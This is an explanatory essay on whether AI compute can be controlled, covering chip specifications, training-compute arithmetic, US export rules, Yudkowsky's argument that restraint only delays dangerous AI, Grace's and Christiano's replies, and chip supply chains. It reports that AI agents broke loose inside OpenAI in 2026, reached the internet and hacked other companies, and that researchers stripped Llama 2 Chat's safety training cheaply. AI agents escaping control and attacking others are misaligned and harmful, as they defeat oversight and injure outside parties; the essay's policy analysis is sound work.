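# Can access to AI computing power be controlled when chips and training methods spread?

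## Chips, computing power and training methods: the basics

Compute governance is the use of rules on computer chips and data centres to monitor, steer or limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" is short for computing power. Interest in the subject arises because a company or country may decide that an AI system is too dangerous to build, but its decision does not bind rivals that have the means to build it. This raises the question of whether anyone can stop rivals from getting those means. They are mainly a large stock of specialised chips and the knowledge of how to train a model on them. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at a port, but nobody can stop the spread of a training method that has already been published.

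### What a GPU does

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. An ordinary computer's central processor has a few powerful cores suited to long chains of varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of weaker cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, because each of several million pixels needs much the same calculation and these calculations can run at the same time.

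Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all of today's AI, all do the same kind of arithmetic. A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that determine what the network does), adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million parameters. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a single pass through the layer takes 200 million operations. None of the 10,000 sums depends on the others, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute them at the same time. The H100, a chip that Nvidia (2022) introduced for data centres, has 528 units called Tensor Cores that only multiply blocks of numbers and add the results. The H100 is called a GPU, or graphics processing unit, because it descends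 from graphics chips, but only two of its 66 processing clusters can draw graphics.

The term "AI chip" covers data-centre processors for AI, including Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

Gaming cards are close relatives. Nvidia (2025) sells its Blackwell design both as a gaming card and as a data-centre chip. Its top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, compares as follows with the H100 and with the Rubin, the company's data-centre chip of 2026:

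| | RTX 5090 (gaming) | H100 (data centre) | Rubin (data centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.8 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second | 22 TB per second |
| Direct link to other chips | none | 900 GB per second | 3,600 GB per second |
| Peak 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | about 840 | about 1,980 | 17,500 |

The gaming card does fairly well in raw speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives it 1,676 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against the 3,958 trillion that Nvidia advertises for the H100. Both figures assume that half of the parameters are zero and that the chip can skip them. Ordinary calculations run at half the rate, so the numbers in the table are lower. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* gives far higher figures for the Rubin.

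The gaming card falls short on memory. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 GB. Holding it takes 13 H100s, or 32 gaming cards with the 32 GB that Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists. Training takes several times as much memory, because the chips must also store corrections for every parameter. Data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and can supply it with data faster than a gaming card's memory can.

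The links between chips matter just as much. When developers spread a model over many chips, the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and a slow connection leaves their arithmetic units idle. H100s exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip connection. A specification sheet from the computer builder Puget Systems, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*, lists the RTX 5090's multi-GPU technology as "Not Available". The cards therefore have to use the general-purpose slot on the computer's main board, which carries 128 GB per second, a seventh of the H100's rate. In the data-centre version of Blackwell, 72 chips share one rack and work almost as a single processor.

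### Training a model, running it, and the word "algorithm"

Training sets a model's parameters, which in a language model start out as random numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software measures how far off the prediction was, works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, and the result is a file of numbers.

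Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses that file without changing it. The model takes in the user's text and produces its answer one token at a time.

Training a model takes far more computation than using it to answer a question. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it handles. Training a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A 1,000-token answer from that model takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly one 50-billionth as much. Someone who already has a trained model can use it with a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train it,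 though serving hundreds of millions of people still takes a very large number of chips.

In arguments about AI and compute, "algorithm" covers more or less everything a developer knows about turning chips and data into a capable model, which is broader than its usual meaning of a step-by-step procedure. This includes the architecture, meaning how many layers the network has, how they connect, and which parameters process each token. It also includes the training recipe, which sets the size of the corrections to the parameters, the order of the training stages, and the precision of the arithmetic. Data preparation is included too. Developers filter and mix text, remove duplicates, and increasingly use older models to help write new examples. Improvements in any of these areas raise algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less training compute to reach a fixed level of ability.

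How much computing power a team gets from a chip depends partly on its training methods. According to Epoch AI, halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and the number formats common in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The gain depends on hardware that supports the shorter format and a training method that keeps the model accurate despite rounding. A team that can train in 8 bits gets up to twice as much computing out of the same H100 as a team that can only train in 16.

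### How many chips a training run takes

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time**

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's product page lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, but this is again the headline figure. According to the small print of the data sheet, the peak for ordinary calculations is half that, or about 989 trillion, which is the right figure to use here.

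No large run reaches its chips' peak speed, because chips stand idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because hardware breaks. If we assume 40% of peak, which is reasonable, each H100 delivers about 396 trillion operations per second. Over ninety days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one chip contributes about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 chips.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30% of peak the developer needs 43,000 chips, and at 50% it needs 26,000. Training in 8 bits at the same 40% halves the requirement to about 16,250. A chip shortage is more likely to delay a run of a given size than to prevent it, because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer. With a tenth of the hardware, the same run takes 900 days instead of 90.

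The newest hardware reduces the count most. At the Rubin's 8-bit speed, and still assuming that chips run at 40% of their peak, about 1,840 chips are enough, or 26 racks of 72 chips each.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates an average price of about $25,000 for the H100 and its close successor, the H200, based on a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had sold four million of them for $100 billion. At that price, 32,500 chips cost about $810 million, not including servers, cables and a building. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so together they draw up to about 23 megawatts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. This is far beyond the means of a hobbyist or a university department, but it is an ordinary capital project for a large company or a government.

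### Counting different chips in one unit

A Rubin is so much faster than an H100 that a simple count of chips means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. A Rubin counts as about 8.8. By this measure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 at more than 15 million H100e, and the stock has grown since. The 32,500 chips in the worked example are about 1/460 of that 15 million. A limit meant to make such a run impossible would have to account for nearly every large cluster in the world.

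H100e can mislead because, as Epoch AI itself warns, it measures theoretical speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the Rubin is only about four times as fast as the H100. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but is better for running large models because it has 141 GB of memory, and H100e does not reflect this advantage. The difference is substantial. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

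Governments need a unit too, because their laws must specify which chips a seller may ship freely. An export licence is a government document that permits a specific export transaction. According to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*, a licence can cover technology as well as goods, and about 95% of items exported from the United States don't need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for most commercial goods, including those with possible military uses. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

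For AI chips the main test is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula: 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so the first two terms together are simply the speed on the data sheet, without the doubling for zeros. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

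**TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800**

The 8-bit figures give the same result (1,979 × 8). TPP multiplies speed by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot get under a limit by quoting a chip's speed in another format. If formats give different values, the highest one counts. A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to put a data-centre chip in the strictest category of control, and the H100 has more than three times that.

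The rules are looser for gaming cards. Those with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside these controls, and those above it may qualify for an exception. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of roughly 6,700, so "GPU" in the legal sense includes some cards sold to consumers.

### Chips and knowledge as things to control

Only one party can hold a chip at a time, and officials can count chips, test them or refuse to let them leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relies on these properties. Exporters seeking case-by-case review of sales of chips such as the H200 to China must report how many units they have shipped to American customers, keep shipments to China and Macau to at most half of that number, and have an independent laboratory test samples from every shipment.

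Chips also go out of date. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips were used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, for a median of 3.9 years after the chips' release. A country that loses access to new chips keeps its old ones, but they fall further behind its rivals' chips each year.

However, customers can use chips they don't possess, for example by renting an H100 over the internet from a data centre abroad. Border checks on hardware don't prevent this by themselves. To address it, the same 2026 BIS rule requires buyers to screen their remote customers and applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

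A training method, unlike a chip, can be shared without giving it up. A researcher can explain a better one to a colleague, who can pass it on to a thousand others for free. There are no physical units to count or return, so a government can try to keep a method secret before publication but cannot recall it afterwards.

Some knowledge is harder to pass on. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which a firm can get by research, licensing, reverse engineering or theft, from the know-how of experienced people. The same distinction applies to AI training. A paper can describe an architecture in full without explaining how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for three months. The quickest way to learn that is to hire someone who has done it.

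Trained parameters are harder to classify because producing them may take 32,500 chips and several months, but the result is a file that can be copied. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on a single hard drive. Anyone who copies the file gets the benefit of the training run without owning the chips used for it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to control exports of the parameters of certain advanced closed-weight models, which are models whose developers keep the parameters to themselves. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so export licensing can't restrict access to them.

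## The view that restraint by some developers only delays the outcome

In point 4 of his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the leading developers could delay a dangerous AI by choosing not to build it, but could not prevent it, because chips and training methods spread. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

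Yudkowsky expects such a system to kill everyone unless its makers first solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims they intend. In point 4 he takes that danger as given and considers how much time people have to solve alignment.

### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky writes that people can't just "decide not to build AGI" because "GPUs are everywhere" and researchers constantly improve and publish algorithms. He predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker actors with smaller and smaller fractions of the world's computing power. In his view, if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay this outcome, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes the passage in connection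 with the worry that even huge efforts might gain only a couple of years.

Yudkowsky does not explain how he arrived at the two years or the five actors. In another essay that Grace quotes, he guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world about a year later. The argument holds for any finite gap, so it does not depend on these numbers being right, but a gap of twenty years would call for very different policies from a gap of one.

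One premise of this view is that chips are widespread. This is true of gaming cards, but few organisations have the 32,500 H100s needed to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The premise becomes plausible only as the number of chips needed falls, so it depends on a second premise, that training methods improve and other developers learn of them. If a company finds a better method and keeps it secret, only that company needs fewer chips.

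The argument also assumes that someone will go ahead. This is persuasive largely because of the kind of harm Yudkowsky has in mind. If a single AI anywhere can kill everyone, restraint has to be unanimous. If six actors have the means to build one and each independently has a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all six refrain is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Yudkowsky had already identified an actor that might not refrain. He wrote that some of the large actors were led by people who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety", and he named Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta.

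### A model of the wait

A small model shows what the premises imply together. Suppose the leader's training run needs R times as much compute as a weaker actor has today. Each year, better methods divide the compute needed for the same result by a, and the actor's own compute grows by a factor of g. After t years the need has shrunk by a^t and the actor's means have grown by g^t. The actor catches up when a^t × g^t = R, which gives a wait in years of

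**t = ln R / (ln a + ln g)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an actor with a hundredth of the compute required, so that R = 100. The other values below are illustrative, and estimates of a differ widely.

| | a | g | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods improve and the actor's chip stock grows | 3 | 1.35 | 3.3 years |
| Methods improve, chip stock frozen | 3 | 1 | 4.2 years |
| Methods frozen, chip stock grows | 1 | 1.35 | 15.3 years |
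| Both frozen | 1 | 1 | endless |

Freezing the actor's chips adds about eleven months to the time it needs to catch up, while freezing methods adds twelve years. This difference depends on methods improving much faster (a) than the actor's compute grows (g). If the actor's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the world's 8-bit capacity, the actor would catch up in 2.2 years, and freezing its chips would nearly double the wait.

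The delay depends on R only through its logarithm, so large differences in chips make modest differences in time. At the rates in the table's first row, controls that removed nine tenths of the actor's chips would add 1.6 years. Yudkowsky's two-year gap would be consistent with followers having about a sixteenth of the compute required.

In the model, training compute is the only obstacle. In practice, a follower also needs data, money and experienced staff, and a shortage of any of these lengthens the wait. But a follower can shorten the wait by stealing the leader's parameters or by accepting a longer training run.

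The most doubtful assumption about restraint is that a, the rate at which training methods improve, stays the same whichever developers abstain. Leading developers find many of the better methods themselves, using the chips they would leave idle if they abstained. If their withdrawal cut a from 3 to 1.5, the wait would rise from 3.3 years to 6.5. If AI systems sped up the search for better methods, a would rise and the wait would shrink.

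### From "GPUs are everywhere" to "Track all GPUs sold"

The argument applies to unilateral restraint, which leaves other developers free to build. It does not show that control is impossible, and Yudkowsky himself states the condition under which a stop would last. The model's condition is slightly weaker than two complete halts. The actor never catches up if a × g is at most 1, so methods can keep improving as long as the actor's available compute falls at least as fast. With a = 3, the actor would have to lose at least two thirds of its usable compute every year. Chips don't wear out that quickly, so this would take a legal limit that keeps falling.

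Yudkowsky proposed such a limit in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and he declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and the closure of all large GPU clusters. He proposed a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He also wanted all GPU sales tracked, and urged the countries in the agreement to be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a rogue data centre outside it.

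This is less of a reversal than it looks. In the article, Yudkowsky describes researchers who fear a catastrophe but keep working because others would go on without them, and he calls on the rest of humanity to help the industry solve its "collective action problem". One developer quitting doesn't solve that problem because the others can carry on, but an enforced rule would bind them too.

In notes added over the next two days, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He thought a scheme that every country had to join voluntarily would be impossible, but that a coalition of nuclear-armed countries could impose one on the rest. He conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent for going further. He also denied having proposed nuclear strikes, saying he meant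 that the coalition should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation.

A falling ceiling gets harder to enforce every year. If it starts at 10^26 FLOP and drops threefold a year, after four years it will be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which roughly 400 H100s can perform in 90 days. After six years, 45 H100s are enough. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. Threefold yearly gains must stop well before then, because thirty years of them would lower the ceiling to about 5 × 10^11 FLOP, which a laptop can perform in about a second, and no method will train a capable model on so little. Even so, a limit on chips alone probably couldn't last for decades unless progress in methods slowed too. Closing the large clusters would help slow it, because researchers use them to test new methods.

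People still make the case against unilateral restraint. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) uses game theory to explain to a general audience why a one-sided slowdown doesn't work, then surveys ways for two countries to check on each other.

### Whether rivals have reason to go ahead

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputes the premise that someone will always build a technology if it is profitable. In her view, people routinely hold back valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue genetically modifying humans, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. Economic pressure can also be surprisingly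 weak, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

These cases count against the idea that technology follows a fixed path. They are weaker evidence against point 4, because most of these restraints can survive an occasional breach. Grace mentions that someone in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies and went to prison for it. The norm survived because a few edited children don't endanger everyone else. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger of AI, punishing the developer afterwards would not help. Biological weapons, also on Grace's list, are closer to the AI case, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them but ran a large secret programme anyway.

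Grace's other line of attack concerns incentives. In an ordinary arms race between two players, as she models it, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. She then adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player ten. One player's expected results are as follows:

| | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
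|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of destruction | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% risk | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Certain destruction | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If there is no risk, building is better whatever the rival does. If destruction is certain, building is always worse, so having a rival is no reason to race. At a 50% risk of destruction, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can hold if each trusts the other to keep to it. With her payoffs, a player should always build when the risk is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%.

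Players act on the risk they believe in. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, far below 45%. But she says she invented her payoffs, which make extinction only ten times as bad as the cost of building. If extinction were a loss of 100 units, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Building in response to a rival would still be worthwhile at risks up to 90%, so two players who would both prefer to stop could keep racing out of fear of each other.

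In Grace's more detailed model, each player divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, an unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into capability. The other player should still put everything into safety and give up its chance of winning, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival. Grace warns that results like this are sensitive to the inputs, but they undermine the assumption that a player facing a racing rival must race as well.

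Restraint may not need a treaty, either. Grace points out that people all over the world avoid eating sand because almost nobody wants to eat it. If good information convinced developers that a system would kill them too, their decisions would no longer be independent, and the 53% in the earlier example would be too low. Restraint of this kind requires every capable developer to be convinced, including those who disdain the subject.

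### What a delay is worth

Yudkowsky's conclusion that restraint only delays the outcome is a strong objection only if delay is worth little. Grace suspects that people tend to treat a delay that "can't be forever" as no delay at all. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a small part of that time well. Relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the Covid pandemic. Grace also suspects that the delay could last longer than a year or two, since regulation and public distaste often slow things down for much longer.

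Some of her suggestions would directly change quantities in the waiting-time model. Governments could regulate the production and trade of computing hardware, and developers could publish less. Before and during the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard and others tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some researchers sent papers to journals to establish credit for a finding, but asked the editors to delay publication. A similar scheme in AI would lower *a* for everyone except the discoverer.

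Delay also has drawbacks, and its timing matters. Safety research may work better on more advanced systems. If so, a developer with a limited lead should slow down later rather than now. And if chips pile up and methods improve while the leaders wait, the first training run after the pause could bring a much larger jump in ability than the run they put off would have. Grace lists several such considerations and finds none decisive. She tentatively guesses that some efforts to slow AI are worthwhile.

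Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts more of Yudkowsky's premises in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He regards "don't build powerful AI systems" as a difficult policy problem because it needs a kind of coordination between countries that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the pressure to defect was much smaller. The response to Covid further lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to the challenge.

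Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how to respond. Yudkowsky argued that because others will catch up, whoever first has an AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", a single step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was to "burn all GPUs", which he said he did not advocate. Christiano replies that a laboratory able to force limits on computers could also dictate a new world order, and that states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence is a more promising way to restrict powerful computers. Success would be historically unusual, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

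Christiano also expects the years before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous to be unusually productive, because AI systems should already be able to speed up alignment research. Aligned systems could also demonstrate the risk convincingly and take up resources that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. If this made the world harder to overpower, doing so would take more compute. If defences doubled the compute needed each year, the wait in the model's first case would grow from 3.3 years to 6.5. If they quadrupled it each year, the weaker actor would practically never catch up.

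He says this doesn't solve the problem, because if people fail to solve alignment, there is no obvious reason to think that AIs will succeed. He concludes only that AI-driven progress need not quickly lead to disaster, since it would speed up alignment research as well as capabilities. Later events fit both his expectation that useful systems would come first and his warning that the problem would remain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a look back a year after the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents that in 2025 could automate hours of a programmer's work. They also report that agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies.

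## The view that chips are the input governments can control

Others accept that training methods spread but hold that governments can control the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this view most fully. Its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They recommend no particular policy and disagree about which policies would be wise.

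They first argue that compute is important. The amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years. Chip prices fell much more slowly than compute use grew, so developers got most of the increase by buying more chips. The first groups to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 had either a lot of compute or large grants from organisations that did.

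Supporters of this view also argue that governments can't rely on policing how people use finished models, because these are cheap to run and easy to copy. To prevent the worst harms, they say, regulators have to act during training, when the developer still needs a large cluster of chips.

### Four properties of compute

The first property the paper lists is detectability. A large AI cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, uses as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and fills a building the size of several football fields. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Outsiders can study such sites even in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

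However, a government would have ways to hide a cluster. Barath Harithas suggests in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that China could put one in an aluminium smelter or near a large dam, where heavy power use would attract no attention. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal whether it is used for AI, and most large ones mainly do other work.

Excludability, the second property, means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published algorithms and data lack this property. In the 1970s, the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

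Compute can also be measured, in units such as H100 equivalents (H100e), while a research team's talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts are a poor substitute, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can monitor or direct researchers.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs, and against the trained model that comes out at the end:

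| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast between compute and algorithms is hard to dispute. The last column is a bigger problem for the paper's view. The paper compares chips to uranium enrichment plants, which inspectors have monitored for decades. Knowing how to design a bomb is of little use without enriched uranium, but someone who copies a model's parameters can skip the step that needs the chips.

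### The supply chain, step by step

An AI chip is designed, fabricated and packaged, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia, the largest designer, accounted for about half of the AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Google is second and growing quickly. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

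If a government stopped Nvidia from selling chips, Google, Amazon and AMD could take over its manufacturing capacity, because all four depend on the same manufacturer. Buyers would probably face a disruptive delay while they switched hardware. But all four companies are American, so the US government can restrict most of the industry's sales at once.

Fabrication means printing circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. The machines produce this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and less than 1% of the light's energy reaches the wafer. Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival could not replace ASML quickly.

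If ASML halted sales, factories could still use the EUV machines they already have, but the halt would limit how fast they could expand and keep new competitors out. A manufacturer without EUV can use older deep-ultraviolet machines and expose each layer of the wafer several times. China's SMIC did this in 2022 to make 7-nanometre-class chips, an advanced generation though not the newest. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, therefore recommends also barring exports to China of the more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines.

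The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers chips of every kind, and TSMC's share of AI chips is higher. A halt at TSMC would stop production of almost all new AI chips, but also of the processors for many of the world's phones and computers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025.

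The same designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix and 33% for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18% for Micron, which is American. SK Hynix had held 64% a year earlier, so the leader's position is less secure than ASML's or TSMC's. If one company stopped deliveries, the other two could not quickly replace its output, because memory is already scarce. If all three stopped, TSMC could still make processors, but designers would have to pair them with slower memory.

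Packaging joins the processor to the stacks of memory. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon that connects them. Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. AI chips use over 90% of packaging capacity of this kind too. A government that wanted fewer AI chips without causing a shortage of phones would therefore do better to restrict high-bandwidth memory or packaging than fabrication.

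None of these steps gives control over chips already sold. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year and few chips went out of use, about three fifths of it is less than a year old. Halting production completely would prevent much growth, but all existing clusters could keep running.

### What governments could do with the control

Sastry and colleagues describe three capacities that control over compute could strengthen. One is visibility, the ability to know who is developing advanced AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model might help design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register in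 which manufacturers and resellers would record every transfer of an AI chip. Because so few factories make advanced chips, it would be hard to make them in secret.

Allocation means deciding who gets compute and for what. The National AI Research Resource, an American programme, gives academics access to machines they could not afford. One suggestion is that governments could similarly favour defensive projects, such as systems that protect computer networks, so that defences are ready before small developers can build the corresponding weapons.

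For enforcement, manufacturers could build chips that exchange data at full speed only with a pre-approved group of other chips. People using a few chips would notice no difference, but nobody could join thousands of them into a cluster without permission. In another scheme, a large training run would begin only after several parties approved it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons require codes from more than one person. The paper calls such technical enforcement "highly speculative". Its case is strongest for visibility, which mostly requires reports from a few large companies.

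### The authors' warnings

The most serious limit on compute governance is that it weakens over time as training methods improve and chips become cheaper. Developers may also learn to split a training run among many smaller data centres, which are harder to find. Proponents of compute governance reply that the most capable models will still need very large clusters as long as extra compute keeps improving results. If they are right, governments can keep monitoring these models, even though they lose control of each level of ability some years after a leading developer first reaches it.

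Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as models like GPT-4. Changing an existing model can take even less compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for $200 on a single GPU.

The controls could also do harm. Reports on what customers compute could expose private information and trade secrets, and spies would target a regulator's collection of these reports. Hackers could misuse a mechanism for switching chips off remotely. A central authority over compute could suppress dissent or come to serve the companies it regulates, and a rule that gives many parties a veto could block useful work.

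Blunt rules are another danger. Officials can't see what each chip is doing, so export controls apply to whole countries and companies, stopping harmless research along with dangerous projects. The controls also encourage smuggling and give the target country a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. A fixed compute threshold can become too loose or too strict within a few years.

To limit these harms, Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware, review thresholds at least once a year, and provide for judicial review. They would reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards. The exemption would cover nearly everyone, since they estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind. Renting enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost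 over $500 million, assuming the cloud price they use of about $5.60 an hour for an H100 and chips running at 30% of peak speed.

But the exemption that protects ordinary users also leaves a gap in the controls, which widens as training methods improve. The paper acknowledges this gap. Extending the controls to consumer chips would threaten privacy again, so it proposes using the large clusters that governments can still supervise to develop defences.

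### Two aims that rely on the same controls

Supporters of chip controls have different goals. Some want to keep a rival country behind. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which IFP quotes, describes denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". IFP wants to maximise America's lead over China in total computing power. It estimated that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China if it banned all chip exports to China and no chips got through. If the United States allowed sales of the B30A, a half-size version of Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, it would gain less than four times as much as China.

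Harithas, of CSIS, shares the aim but doubts that national totals are the right measure. He writes that the controls "are not primarily about semiconductors themselves" but about AI. China needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and he thinks it can already match clusters of 100,000 chips. He expects the controls to matter most later, if a single frontier model needs millions of chips and a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestically made chips is no longer enough.

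Others want to keep any developer, including their own country's, from going too fast. They include Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Sastry and colleagues discuss this aim without endorsing it. They mention, among other reasons for a slowdown, that leading developers may be unable to protect dangerous models from theft and that slower growth in compute could let safety work "catch up".

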